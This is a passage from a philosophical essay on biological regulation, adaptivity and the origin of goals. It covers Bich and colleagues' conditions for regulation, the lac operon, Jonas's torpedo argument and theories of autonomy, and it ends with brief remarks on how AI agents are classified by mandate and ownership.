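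Self-production also doesn't guarantee that a system corrects its errors. If the toy cell loses half its membrane, leaving 4 units of membrane and 8 of metabolism, both are at 6 at the next step and stay there. The cell survives and goes on renewing itself, but nothing in it measures the loss or brings the membrane back to 8. It has closure and precariousness but no reference value, let alone one it could select or change.

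## What does regulation require beyond stability?

The toy cell survives losing half its membrane without detecting the damage, and a candle flame survives a light draught in much the same way. The flame bends while the wax keeps melting, and straightens when the air is still. In *Adaptivity*, Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) describe flames and hurricanes as able to last within a certain range of conditions but unable to compensate for new ones.

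Biologists often use the word "regulation" for any recovery from a disturbance. In *Biological regulation*, Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015) object that this groups a chemical mixture returning to equilibrium with a bacterium switching on genes. They reserve "regulation" for responses that depend on a specialised part of the system, and call the rest dynamic stability. An observer therefore has to know how a system recovers to tell the two apart.

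### Stability spread through a network

The main example of dynamic stability in "Biological regulation" is the chemoton, a hypothetical minimal cell designed by the Hungarian chemical engineer Tibor Gánti. It consists of three chemical cycles, which process nutrients, copy chain-like molecules and build a membrane. The cycles supply one another, so a change in one affects the others. If nutrients run short, the cycle that processes them slows down, and the other two slow down for lack of material. In computer simulations the chemoton adjusts to such changes and survives. The whole network produces this response, and no cycle controls the others.

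Gánti and Di Paolo both thought the copying cycle might have the beginnings of a regulatory role, because it starts only when the concentration of its raw material passes a threshold. Bich and colleagues reply that this threshold merely delays one cycle relative to the others.

Bich and colleagues also exclude a common kind of negative feedback from regulation. In many cells, an enzyme carries out the first step in a chain of reactions, and the chain's end product binds to the enzyme and slows it down. When the product runs low, the enzyme speeds up again. An engineer could reasonably call this feedback control. Bich and colleagues consider it a borderline case but still classify it as stability, because the only controller is the enzyme, which also carries out a step in the chain.

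In practice, networks without a specialised regulator are slow to adjust as a whole, because a disturbance in one place has to spread through many local interactions. The delay is longer in larger networks. It is also hard for such a network to have several overall states and reach the right one for each disturbance. A regulator can switch the system directly from one state to another.

### The five conditions

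Bich and colleagues call the network that produces and maintains a cell's components its constitutive regime, C. A regulatory subsystem, R, has to meet five conditions.

1. C produces R, so the regulator comes from within the living system.
2. R is dynamically decoupled from C. Although C produces it, R operates at a different dynamical scale and under different stoichiometric requirements.
3. Specific changes in internal or external conditions activate R, rather than a change in the concentration of R's own components.
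4. The function of R is to shift the system, reversibly or irreversibly, between distinct regimes that are available to it, depending on the changes that activate R.
5. The new regime can cope with the new conditions. This extends the range of disturbances to which the system can respond quickly and efficiently, and gives it more ways of functioning.

Enzymes and membranes already control the cell's reactions. R controls those controllers, so Bich and colleagues call regulation second-order control.

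The second condition involves stoichiometry, the proportions in which substances react. In the chemoton, these proportions tie the speed of each cycle to the speed of the others. A regulator also gets its materials and energy from metabolism, but once it exists, what it does depends on its structure and the signal it receives. Similarly, a car factory pays for its fire alarm and powers it, but making more cars doesn't set the alarm off.

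### How a bacterium changes sugars

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* prefers glucose but can also live on lactose, the sugar in milk. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod published a model of how it switches between them. Bich and colleagues check their conditions against this case. The genes for three proteins lie side by side in the bacterium's DNA, in a unit called the *lac* operon. One of these proteins lets lactose into the cell, and another splits it into simpler sugars. Making the proteins takes energy and space, which the cell would waste if it had no lactose or still had plenty of glucose.

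Two other proteins respond to which sugars are available. The first, the repressor, sits on the DNA next to the three genes and stops the cell from copying them. When lactose enters, the cell converts a little of it into a related molecule. This molecule binds to the repressor, which changes shape and comes off the DNA. The second protein, the activator, helps the copying machinery attach to the DNA, but only after binding a small molecule called cAMP, which builds up when glucose is scarce.

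| Glucose | Lactose | Repressor | Activator | Lactose proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | On the DNA | Inactive | Almost none |
| Present | Present | Released | Inactive | Few |
| Absent | Absent | On the DNA | Active | Almost none |
| Absent | Present | Released | Active | Many |

A bacterium in a mixture of the two sugars therefore uses up the glucose first. As the glucose runs out, cAMP builds up, the activator attaches, and the cell starts making large amounts of the lactose proteins. Growth pauses during the switch and then resumes on lactose.

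The case meets all five conditions. The cell makes the repressor and the activator itself. According to Bich and colleagues, it contains a roughly constant number of repressor copies, only about four, so the switch works through changes in the proteins' shape rather than their amount. Sugars in the surroundings trigger these changes. The switch moves the cell from metabolizing glucose to metabolizing lactose, which lets it live on the sugar available.

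Mutant bacteria whose switch lacks a working repressor still break down glucose, build proteins and divide, and they make the lactose proteins even when there is no lactose. The repressor therefore carries out none of the processes it controls. In the feedback loop, by contrast, the enzyme that senses the end product also carries out the first reaction, so removing it stops the whole chain.

This division of labour supports the distinction better than the chemistry does. Bich and colleagues add in a note that the input to a regulator cannot be the concentration of metabolites "directly", or regulation would be reduced to dynamic stability. Taken strictly, this seems to exclude the *lac* operon too, because the molecule made from lactose releases the repressor by binding to it. A higher concentration of that molecule releases more repressors, just as a higher concentration of the end product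 slows more copies of the enzyme.

The regulated process can still affect a decoupled regulator. The proteins that the lac operon encodes let lactose into the cell and convert some of it into the molecule that releases the repressor, so they change what the regulator senses. The regulator is independent only in that its response depends on its own structure.

Molecular biologists exploit this independence with IPTG, a synthetic compound that releases the repressor but that the bacterium cannot digest. A bacterium given IPTG makes the proteins for using lactose even if there is no lactose. Laboratories often put a gene of their choice under the control of this switch and add IPTG when they want the bacterium to make that gene's protein. IPTG then works much like a thermostat's dial, which shows that people outside a cell can control a regulator the cell has made for itself.

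### Better and worse

Regulation may also explain how things can go better or worse for a system. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) argues that self-production alone cannot explain this, because a system either continues producing itself or stops. By that standard, a starving bacterium is doing as well as a well-fed one as long as both are still producing themselves.

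On this argument, self-production lacks adaptivity. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, distinguish between moving towards and away from the limits within which it can survive. When it is close enough to a limit, it acts to slow or reverse any movement towards that limit.

Suppose a cell dies if its energy reserve reaches 0, and an adaptive cell begins to respond when its reserve is 5 or less. One cell's reserve has gone from 9 to 7 to 5, and another's from 1 to 3 to 5. Both now have the same reserve, but only the first is heading for death. If the cells are adaptive, the first might shut down a process that uses a lot of energy while the second carries on as before. Ashby's homeostat changed its connections only after a needle had crossed a limit. A designer could set such a limit well short of the fatal value, as pain does for the kitten by the fire, but the limit alone would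 not distinguish a falling reserve of 5 from a rising one.

Barandiaran and Moreno adopt Di Paolo's definition but hold that a weaker kind of good and bad exists before adaptivity. On their view, pumping ions out through the membrane is good for a cell because the cell could not exist without it, even if nothing in the cell registers this. Their example is an organism that holds its temperature at 42 °C against every disturbance, although 42 °C is harmful to it. The organism is regulating its temperature, but badly. The standard for judging this comes from what the organism needs to survive, not from the reference value, which the organism keeps to perfectly.

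The example suggests that Di Paolo's argument combines the claim that self-maintenance may be enough to make some conditions worse *for* a system with the claim that the system needs adaptivity to *treat* them as worse. The first claim could seem to imply that a candle about to go out is worse off than one burning brightly. Barandiaran and Moreno can exclude the candle because it doesn't build anything like a membrane to control what reaches it. Di Paolo can exclude it more simply, because a candle does nothing differently when it is about to go out.

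Adaptivity is not enough to give a system a good of its own either. A phone that dims its screen when the battery falls to 20%, but not while it is charging, distinguishes a falling reserve from a rising one and acts before the reserve runs out. Its owner has a reason to mind a flat battery, but the phone itself would be just as intact. Di Paolo's adaptivity therefore supplements self-production rather than replacing it.

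The *lac* operon also fits the definition of adaptivity less well than it fits the five conditions. It monitors two sugars, which are only signs of how close the cell is to starving. These signs are fairly reliable in a bacterium's usual surroundings, because natural selection has favoured switches that respond to them usefully. IPTG produces the sign without the nourishment it usually indicates. Any regulator that relies on a sign can respond wrongly in this way, and the more independent it is of metabolism, the fewer other ways it has to detect the error.

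### Adapting through behaviour

The *lac* operon changes processes inside the cell. *E. coli* can also swim to a place with more sugar, and Barandiaran and Moreno treat this as a further kind of adaptivity, which they call adaptive agency. The bacterium alternates between swimming forwards and tumbling, which turns it in a random direction. Receptors on its surface compare the present concentration of an attractant, such as sugar, with the concentration a moment earlier. If the concentration is falling, a signal protein called CheY picks up a phosphate group, attaches to the motors that turn the bacterium's tail-like flagella, and reverses their rotation, which makes the bacterium tumble. Tumbles are rarer while the concentration is rising, so on average the bacterium moves towards the source.

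Bich and colleagues count this as regulation too, because the signal works through CheY's structure, not the amount of CheY the cell has made. Unlike in the *lac* operon, the response passes through the environment. The bacterium's movement changes the concentration around it, and so what it senses next. Agency in this sense does not require movement. Barandiaran and Moreno give the example of a plant that secretes chemicals against a fungus and detects the results.

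Chemical signalling of this kind does not suit large, fast animals. Molecules take too long to diffuse across a big body, and too many signalling reactions in one cell interfere with its metabolism. Nerve cells solve both problems by sending electrical signals along fixed paths. Metabolism builds the nervous system and supplies its energy, but what a nerve cell does next depends mostly on other nerve cells and on the senses. Barandiaran (2004), in *Behavioral Adaptive Autonomy*, adds that metabolism indicates only whether a way of behaving is working, not which of the many workable ones to choose. For example, hunger may drive a fox to look for food, but it doesn't determine whether the fox hunts rabbits or raids dustbins.

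Barandiaran and Moreno acknowledge that, in this account, the limits of survival are "externally defined" for the nervous system's control of movement, because the rest of the body sets them. Considered alone, the nervous system resembles a thermostat whose setting comes from elsewhere. Only the whole animal contains both the regulator and the needs it serves.

### Does every self-maintaining system need a regulator?

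Some self-maintaining systems can probably do without a regulator. Barandiaran and Moreno's example is *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids. Its surroundings hardly change, and it has lost most of its adaptive mechanisms during its evolution. They consider it alive because it still produces itself and exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, but they don't consider it adaptive. This conflicts with their statement elsewhere in the paper that all present-day organisms are adaptive. The two statements are compatible only if *Buchnera* retains a little adaptivity, which they may have meant, since they describe it as only close to a system with no regulator. Either way, *Buchnera* can survive with little or no adaptivity because the aphid keeps its surroundings steady.

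The history of life also suggests that regulation requires more than stability. Bich and colleagues think that early protocells, the chemical forerunners of living cells, maintained themselves through dynamic stability before they had regulators. Barandiaran and Moreno find it hard to imagine how a control mechanism that served a cell's needs could arise without natural selection. If so, selection must have had something to act on before regulators existed.

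More recent work gives regulation a larger role. Bich (2024), in *Biological Organization*, writes that self-production and self-regulation "go hand in hand", and makes regulatory control part of the core of the theory. One of his examples is a cyanobacterium that gets energy from light and fixes nitrogen from the air. Both processes help keep the bacterium alive, but they would interfere with each other if they ran at the same time, because photosynthesis releases oxygen, which damages the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. The bacterium's internal clock separates them by switching on different genes by day and by night. The need for regulation therefore seems to depend on how variable a system's surroundings are and how many incompatible things it has to do.

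Multiple regulators need not form a chain of command. Bich and Bechtel (2026) argue in *Autonomy and Heterarchy* that organisms usually have a heterarchy, in which control does not all run down from a single top, although people tend to assume a pyramid. Their main example is blood sugar in mammals. The pancreas releases insulin when blood sugar rises, nerves from the brain change how much it releases, and insulin in turn acts on the brain. Such an organism has no highest loop, so Powers's question about what sets the highest reference value does not arise in its original form. One can still ask why the regulators hold blood sugar near one level and not another.

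### An engineered supervisor

Engineers can build something very like the *lac* operon. Some houses have both a heat pump and a gas boiler. The heat pump is cheaper to run in mild weather but less effective in severe cold, so a supervisory controller switches between them based on the outdoor temperature. The controller is decoupled from the heaters, since it draws only a little electricity and its own circuits determine which heater runs. A specific change in the weather activates it, it switches between two available regimes, and the new regime copes with the cold. If someone removed the controller and turned on either heater by hand, that heater would still work.

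The controller fails the first condition because the heating system did not produce it. The fifth condition, as Bich and colleagues state it, requires a regulator's action to help maintain the system itself. Keeping the people in the house warm arguably doesn't meet this condition, but many boilers also have a frost sensor that protects the boiler by firing the burner when the water in it is close to freezing, so that the pipes don't burst. A supervisor can therefore detect a danger to the system it belongs to and switch that system into a safer regime before any damage occurs, even if the system has made none of its parts.

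Second-order regulation is therefore not enough for autonomy. Like the chemical plant's controller, the two-heater system is to a small extent self-regulating in the strict sense, but an installer supplied the rules for both heaters and the temperature at which it switches between them. This is consistent with the view of Bich and colleagues, whose conditions apply to systems that already produce themselves and who regard regulation in artefacts as the work of human designers. Barandiaran and Moreno likewise hold that artificial systems can be adaptive only because people impose the standards of success.

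The first condition thus accounts for most of the distinction between organisms and machines, and it concerns who makes the regulator, not who designed it. Researchers can insert into a bacterium a ring of DNA carrying two genes, one for a pump that expels the antibiotic tetracycline and one for a repressor that keeps the pump switched off until tetracycline arrives. The bacterium then copies the DNA, makes the repressor, detects the drug and pumps it out. It meets all five conditions even though the researchers chose its regulator.

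## Can a goal that came from outside become the system's own?

The researchers who gave a bacterium a pump for expelling tetracycline chose what its new regulator would do, but the bacterium itself dies if the pump fails. Hans Jonas accused the cyberneticists of overlooking the difference between serving a purpose and having one. A hammer serves a purpose when a carpenter drives in a nail, but the purpose is the carpenter's. Jonas thought that a machine with feedback likewise served a purpose without having one, however well it corrected its errors.

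### The pilot and the torpedo

*Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs 2022) reconstructs Jonas's main argument. Suppose a human pilot steers a torpedo towards a ship. The torpedo is his instrument, and the purpose of sinking the ship belongs to him and would leave with him if he could climb out. Now suppose he is replaced by a device that receives signals from the ship and moves the rudder. The device is another mechanical part and has no more purpose than the rudder does. Jonas thought it would make no sense for the whole torpedo to gain a purpose merely because a device had replaced the pilot.

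The argument is appealing partly because each mechanical part works blindly. But the cells in the pilot's brain also work blindly, and none of them has the goal of sinking a ship. Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, attributes intelligence to a system of interacting nerve cells and not to any single cell. She also describes a ship that keeps to its course even though each crew member follows a simple script, such as taking a reading and passing it on, and not even the officers have a picture of the whole voyage. If blind parts ruled out purpose in the whole, the pilot would have no purpose either. Jonas therefore needs to identify something about the way a living thing's parts are put together that the torpedo lacks.

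The goal in the example also came from outside. A commander usually chooses which ship to attack, and the pilot adopts that goal by accepting the mission. If the purpose is still the pilot's, as the argument assumes, then a goal can come from someone else and become one's own.

### Need and benefit

Jonas argues that living things act from need. A torpedo can lie in storage for years and still work, but a pilot has to keep breathing and eating because his body constantly breaks down and rebuilds itself, and he dies if this stops. Jonas calls this condition "needful freedom", which Sachs explains as an organism having some independence from its surroundings while depending on them for the material and energy that keep it going. In Jonas's view, describing an animal as a loop from signal to movement and back leaves out why the outcome matters to it.

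However, the word "need" has a weaker and a stronger sense. A candle needs oxygen in the weaker sense that it would go out without oxygen, while a sick dog needs a vet in the stronger sense that going without one would be bad for the dog. Jonas's argument requires the stronger sense, but an organism's need to keep rebuilding itself establishes only the weaker one.

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau makes the stronger sense part of the definition of a goal. He starts with a marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom after a small push in any direction. The marble behaves as if it had a goal, and defenders of cybernetic definitions had tried to exclude such cases by requiring more complexity. Bedau answers with a series of pendulums whose added complexity brings them no closer to having a goal. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature.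 Another has a steel bob above a magnet, so that two independent forces bring it back to rest. In the most elaborate version, the temperature depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bedau concludes that value is what separates systems with goals from the marble and the pendulums. He imagines an animal with a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance. The marble moves exactly as before, but its movement now helps the animal stay upright, so it is part of a system with a goal. In Bedau's sense, something is good for a thing only if it promotes or partly constitutes the thing's own interests, and those interests don't depend on how much anyone else values the thing. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to last, but Bedau thinks it has no interests for the water to promote.

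Bedau allows a system to be goal-directed even if it does not itself benefit. A steam engine's governor, which holds the engine's speed steady, qualifies because it is good for the people who use the engine. One can therefore restate Jonas's distinction in terms of who benefits. The governor serves a purpose because its users benefit, while a woodpecker hunting for grubs has a purpose because the woodpecker benefits.

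This version of the distinction works better for whole systems than for individual goals. A smoker who goes out in the rain to buy cigarettes has a goal, although achieving it is bad for the smoker. Bedau also acknowledges that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools don't would require a theory of value, which he does not provide. Biologists and philosophers have looked for that explanation in an organism's evolutionary history and in its present organisation.

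### Did natural selection set the organism's goals?

Woodpeckers hunt for grubs because, among their ancestors, those that did so left more offspring. Natural selection therefore seems to have supplied the woodpecker's goal much as a factory supplies a thermostat's. Daniel Dennett developed this objection in his essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality". He imagined someone who plans to hibernate in a capsule in order to see the twenty-fifth century, and who builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot can move the capsule, find energy and make new plans as circumstances change. It may set itself many goals its builder never thought of, but it seems to do so only in the service of the builder's purpose. Dennett argued that people stand in the same relation to their genes as the robot does to the sleeper.

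*Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* explains why this strategy is surprising. People often argue that a computer cannot think because its states get their meaning from a programmer, whereas human thoughts have meaning of their own. Most critics try to show that computers can have meaning of their own too. Dennett instead accepts that a computer's meaning is borrowed and says the same of human meaning. *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett, 1994) recalls that many philosophers dismissed the idea as too radical, although nobody disputes the biology behind it: bodies are products of a design process that tracks, in the first instance, the "interests" of genes.

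The two cases differ, as the quotation marks around "interests" suggest. The sleeper wants to reach the twenty-fifth century, but neither genes nor natural selection want anything, so an organism can't have got its goals from someone else's purposes the way the robot did. This answers only part of the objection. If an accident in assembly made a sealed thermostat keep a room at 20 degrees, nobody would have chosen that temperature, but that wouldn't make it the thermostat's own goal.

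Sachs gives a different reply, taken from theorists of biological organisation. Selection can explain why woodpeckers with certain traits survived, but it operates on populations of organisms, and those organisms must already be doing things to stay alive. Selection therefore presupposes goal-directed activity and cannot be its source. As a claim about selection in general, this is too strong. In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues supplied RNA molecules with a copying enzyme in a test tube, and over many rounds of copying, selection favoured shorter molecules that copied faster, even though the molecules had no goals. The reply is defensible if it claims only that a history of selection explains how an organism came to have its goals, and that something about the organism now may explain why they are its own.

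### Norms from history and norms from organisation

Two families of theory try to explain how an organism can succeed or fail by a standard that no designer imposed. According to selected-effect theories, the standard comes from history, because a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in earlier generations. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* reports that philosophers still disagree about whether such theories give purpose a place in nature or reduce it to a by-product of evolution.

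Organisational theories, including the closure account of the heart's function, base the standard on how an organism currently maintains itself. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, add that the standard covers how fast a part works and changes with the state of the rest of the body. For example, someone who has been holding their breath needs to breathe faster afterwards.

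The two kinds of theory agree about ordinary cases and disagree about unusual ones.

| Case | Judged by past selection | Judged by present self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| A heart that has pumped weakly since birth | Defective, because strong pumping helped ancestors survive | Defective, because the rest of the body depends on stronger pumping |
| A replica of a bacterium that forms by pure chance | Its parts have no functions, because it has no ancestors | Its parts have the same functions as those of any bacterium |
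| A Pacific salmon that swims upstream, spawns and dies | The swim succeeds | The swim destroys the salmon |

The chance replica would swim towards sugar and starve without it, as other bacteria do, so it is hard to believe that its parts have no functions. A selected-effect theorist can reply that no such replica will ever form and that biologists need a theory of real organisms. The salmon is a real organism that causes trouble for organisational theories, because few animals pursue a goal as persistently as a salmon going upstream. An organisational theorist could treat successive generations as a single system that maintains itself. But then spawning would maintain the lineage at the expense of the individual fish, which would make the salmon rather like Dennett's robot.

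One advantage of organisational theories is that they can explain how a goal from outside becomes an organism's own. Laboratories grow some bacteria with an added gene for a pump that expels tetracycline, and others with an added gene for human insulin. The second kind make the insulin themselves, but no part of them depends on it, and making it only uses up energy and material. On an organisational theory, therefore, expelling the drug is a bacterium's own purpose when it lives in a dish with tetracycline, while making insulin is only a purpose it serves, although people inserted both genes. Researchers often put a gene they want on the same ring of DNA as a gene for antibiotic resistance, then add the antibiotic, which kills any bacterium that loses the ring. The bacterium then serves the researchers' purpose because they have tied that purpose to something it needs.

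### Habits and a hidden toy

Most human goals have little to do with day-to-day survival. Barandiaran and Rama extend the organisational theory to these goals, starting with habits. Repeating a habit strengthens the connections in the brain and muscles that make the next repetition more likely. A habit therefore maintains itself, but they say a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. They think an identity with norms of its own arises only when many habits depend on one another.

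Suppose a man starts running because his doctor tells him to. At first he runs only when he remembers the doctor's advice. A year later he sleeps badly if he misses a run, most of his friends belong to the running club, and he plans his holidays around races. The goal came from the doctor, but so much else in his life now depends on it that it seems to be his own. On this view, a goal can become a person's own gradually, without the person ever choosing it.

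Barandiaran and Rama also propose that failing to reach a goal must make a difference to what the system does next. A faulty washing machine that keeps running the same programme is not trying to get the clothes clean. They contrast the machine with infants in an experiment devised by the psychologist Jean Piaget. An adult hides a toy at place A, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it there several times. The adult then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds, the infant often reaches for A again.

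They explain the mistake as a conflict between a habit of reaching towards A and a short-term memory of seeing the toy go to B. The habit seems to be tied to posture, because infants do significantly better if they stand up for the trials at B. After a wrong search, infants look more at the people around them, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. The adult chose the toy and both hiding places, but the infant was trying to get the toy, so a wrong search is still a failure by the infant's own standard.

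Sensitivity to failure does not by itself show that a goal belongs to a system. A robot vacuum cleaner stuck under a chair may try one direction after another because somebody programmed it to. Barandiaran and Rama can answer this objection because they also require a goal to be part of a larger network of goals, with maintaining the whole way of life at the top. The infant who gives up on the toy may get frustrated or turn to a parent, whereas nothing else in the vacuum cleaner depends on whether the floor gets clean.

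### Upbringing, endorsement and manipulation

Parents, schools and friends shape a person's desires in much more detail than a factory shapes a thermostat's setting, yet people usually count as autonomous. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that whether a desire is a person's own depends on their attitude to it. He described two drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. One hates his craving and wishes it would not move him to act, while the other is happy with his and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt thought the willing addict had made the desire his own and the unwilling addict had not, even though the craving might have the same cause in both.

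A second-order desire is a desire about which desires to act on. It is somewhat like a loop that sets another loop's reference value, and it leads to a similar regress. The philosopher Gary Watson asked why a second-order desire should count as the person's own any more than a first-order desire does, since it is also just a desire and could have come from anywhere. The same question applies to a third-order desire. Frankfurt later answered that the regress stops when a person is satisfied with a desire, meaning that nothing in them tends to change it. But a person can be manipulated into being satisfied with a desire.

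Alfred Mele gave an example in 1995 of values imposed from outside. Ann is a philosopher who works all day because she loves it. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work from Beth and hires brainwashers, who study Ann and give Beth the same values overnight. When Beth wakes up, she wants to work all day, and after thinking it over she endorses the desire as wholeheartedly as Ann does. Mele thought Beth was still less autonomous than Ann, because the brainwashers had bypassed her ability to assess and change her own values. If he was right, a person can fully endorse a desire without being autonomous in having it.

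Frankfurt accepted such conclusions. He replied to his critics that circumstances beyond our control form us all, and that it makes no difference whether those circumstances are natural forces or the work of a manipulator. His position is consistent, but it makes it hard to explain why what the dean did to Beth was worse than giving her a persuasive talk.

Historical accounts of autonomy explain this by adding a condition on how a person came to have a desire. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. A doctor who learns that she chose medicine partly because her father praised her whenever she bandaged a doll might well be content with that. She would probably feel differently if she learned that he had drugged her food to make her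 love medicine. A clever manipulator could make her content with being drugged too, so Christman also required that her reflection be free of distorting influences.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, apply a historical condition to agents in general, including animals and possible artificial agents. They call an agent authentic if its actions relate to what it has learned as an individual and do not result from manipulative or distorting outside influences. A laboratory robot that plans and runs its own experiments can keep going without help, but its makers still prescribe what it does. They also say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but are not authentic, because such an organism's response to light seems to depend entirely on its kind and not on its own experience. An organisational theorist, who judges ownership by what an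 individual depends on rather than what it has learned, would regard the same response as the organism's own if it helped to keep the organism alive.

Childhood is a difficulty for any historical account. A two-year-old cannot assess the values her parents teach her, so nobody acquires their earliest values through reflection. Mele could answer that parents do not bypass a child's ability to assess values if the child does not yet have that ability. But the same answer applies to an adult who comes into existence all at once, like the exact replica of himself that Donald Davidson imagined lightning producing in a swamp. The replica would start with a complete set of values, and the lightning would have bypassed nothing, because nobody was there before. An engineer who built a thinking machine and chose its first values would not have bypassed anything either. If upbringing is compatible with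 autonomy because children have no values to override, then a machine could also be autonomous even though its first goals came from its designer. It would matter more whether the machine could later assess those goals and change them.

### Steering by a map

To assess a goal, a system needs a way to consider it alongside other goals and the facts. Ismael's distinction between self-organisation and self-governance helps describe what this involves. A termite colony is self-organising. It builds elaborate structures and stores food, although each termite responds only to its immediate surroundings and nothing in the colony contains a plan. Ismael's example of self-governance is a ship whose crew plots readings on a map showing where the ship is and where it is heading. Commands to the crew are based on this map, and as the ship moves, the crew updates the map with new readings.

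According to Ismael, the difference shows in how the link between stimulus and response changes. A termite colony responds to the same external conditions in much the same way each time, and its responses change slowly. A ship that passes a lighthouse may turn left on the outward journey and right on the way home, because its response depends on its position relative to its destination. The map also lets the ship use stored information about places out of sight. The ship may also change its destination if new readings show that a harbour is closed.

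A self-governing system can still have a goal that someone else chose. Ismael says that self-governing systems form goals, but her examples include missiles that navigate by an onboard satellite receiver, and the people who launch such a missile choose its target. If Jonas had given his torpedo a map, it would have governed itself in Ismael's sense and still served somebody else's purpose. A central map can even make it easier to supply a goal from outside. Ismael observes that you can get a person to pack a suitcase just by asking, and the person coordinates the movements. Nobody can ask an ant colony to do anything. Self-governance is therefore better seen as part of what a system needs to assess its goals than as proof that it has assessed them.

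### Who can withdraw the authority?

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, classifies AI agents by whether anybody holds a mandate over them, meaning an authorisation that says what the agent may do on that person's behalf and that the person can revoke. Ferreira counts an agent as autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, even if somebody else originally gave it its goals. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous in this sense. Agents under a mandate are classed as delegated, such as a program that completes a coding task for a developer. A thermostat is neither, because it responds at a fixed threshold without weighing anything and so falls below Ferreira's minimum for an agent.

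Ferreira separates the mandate from the practical power to keep an agent running or shut it down, and calls the party with that power the agent's owner. For example, a company may run an assistant for a customer who holds the mandate. If the customer revokes the mandate, the assistant may no longer act for the customer, although the company can keep it running. If the company shuts the assistant down, it stops regardless of what the customer wants. Even an autonomous agent has an owner in this sense, who is responsible for it.

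Ferreira's rule is useful for deciding who has to answer for what an agent does, and people can often check who holds the authority. But the rule concerns practical independence, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a goal of one's own. Suppose a household assistant's only user dies and nobody takes over the authority to direct it. On Ferreira's rule the assistant has become autonomous, yet it has not gained a goal of its own, because it goes on ordering the same groceries for the same reasons as before. An employee is not independent in this sense, since she works under instructions that her employer can withdraw at any time, but she may still care about the work for her own reasons and carry on with it unpaid if the company closes.

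### Norms without feelings

Jonas connected need with emotion. He thought that an animal's concern for its own existence appears as appetite and fear. As Sachs explains, Jonas imagined an observer who knew all the laws of physics and nothing else. This observer would see particles come together for a while and move apart, but would miss that an organism is a single thing that keeps itself going. Jonas thought that people recognise this, and other living things' concern for their own existence, because they know from their own bodies what being alive is like.

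Sachs thinks Jonas was right to criticise cybernetics but wrong to hold that science could not explain purpose in organisms. An observer can find out from outside which parts of a bacterium maintain which others, and what the bacterium takes from its surroundings to do so. Sachs also discusses Villalobos and Ward's complaint that Jonas starts from human experience and projects it onto all of life. The complaint seems fair for science, since how hunger feels to a person is poor evidence of how anything feels to a bacterium.

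Things can go well or badly for an organism whether or not it feels anything. Bedau says that water is in a plant's interests because it makes the plant better off, although the plant presumably has no attitude to water and so cannot *take* an interest in it. A patient under a general anaesthetic may feel nothing, but their body still regulates its blood sugar, and a surgeon's mistake is still bad for them. Self-maintenance may therefore be enough to give a system norms but not to make it conscious.

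Jonas could object that need without feeling is only dependence, like a candle's dependence on oxygen. But a bacterium, unlike a candle, rebuilds its parts and acts when its food runs short, and an observer can establish both facts without knowing whether the bacterium feels anything.
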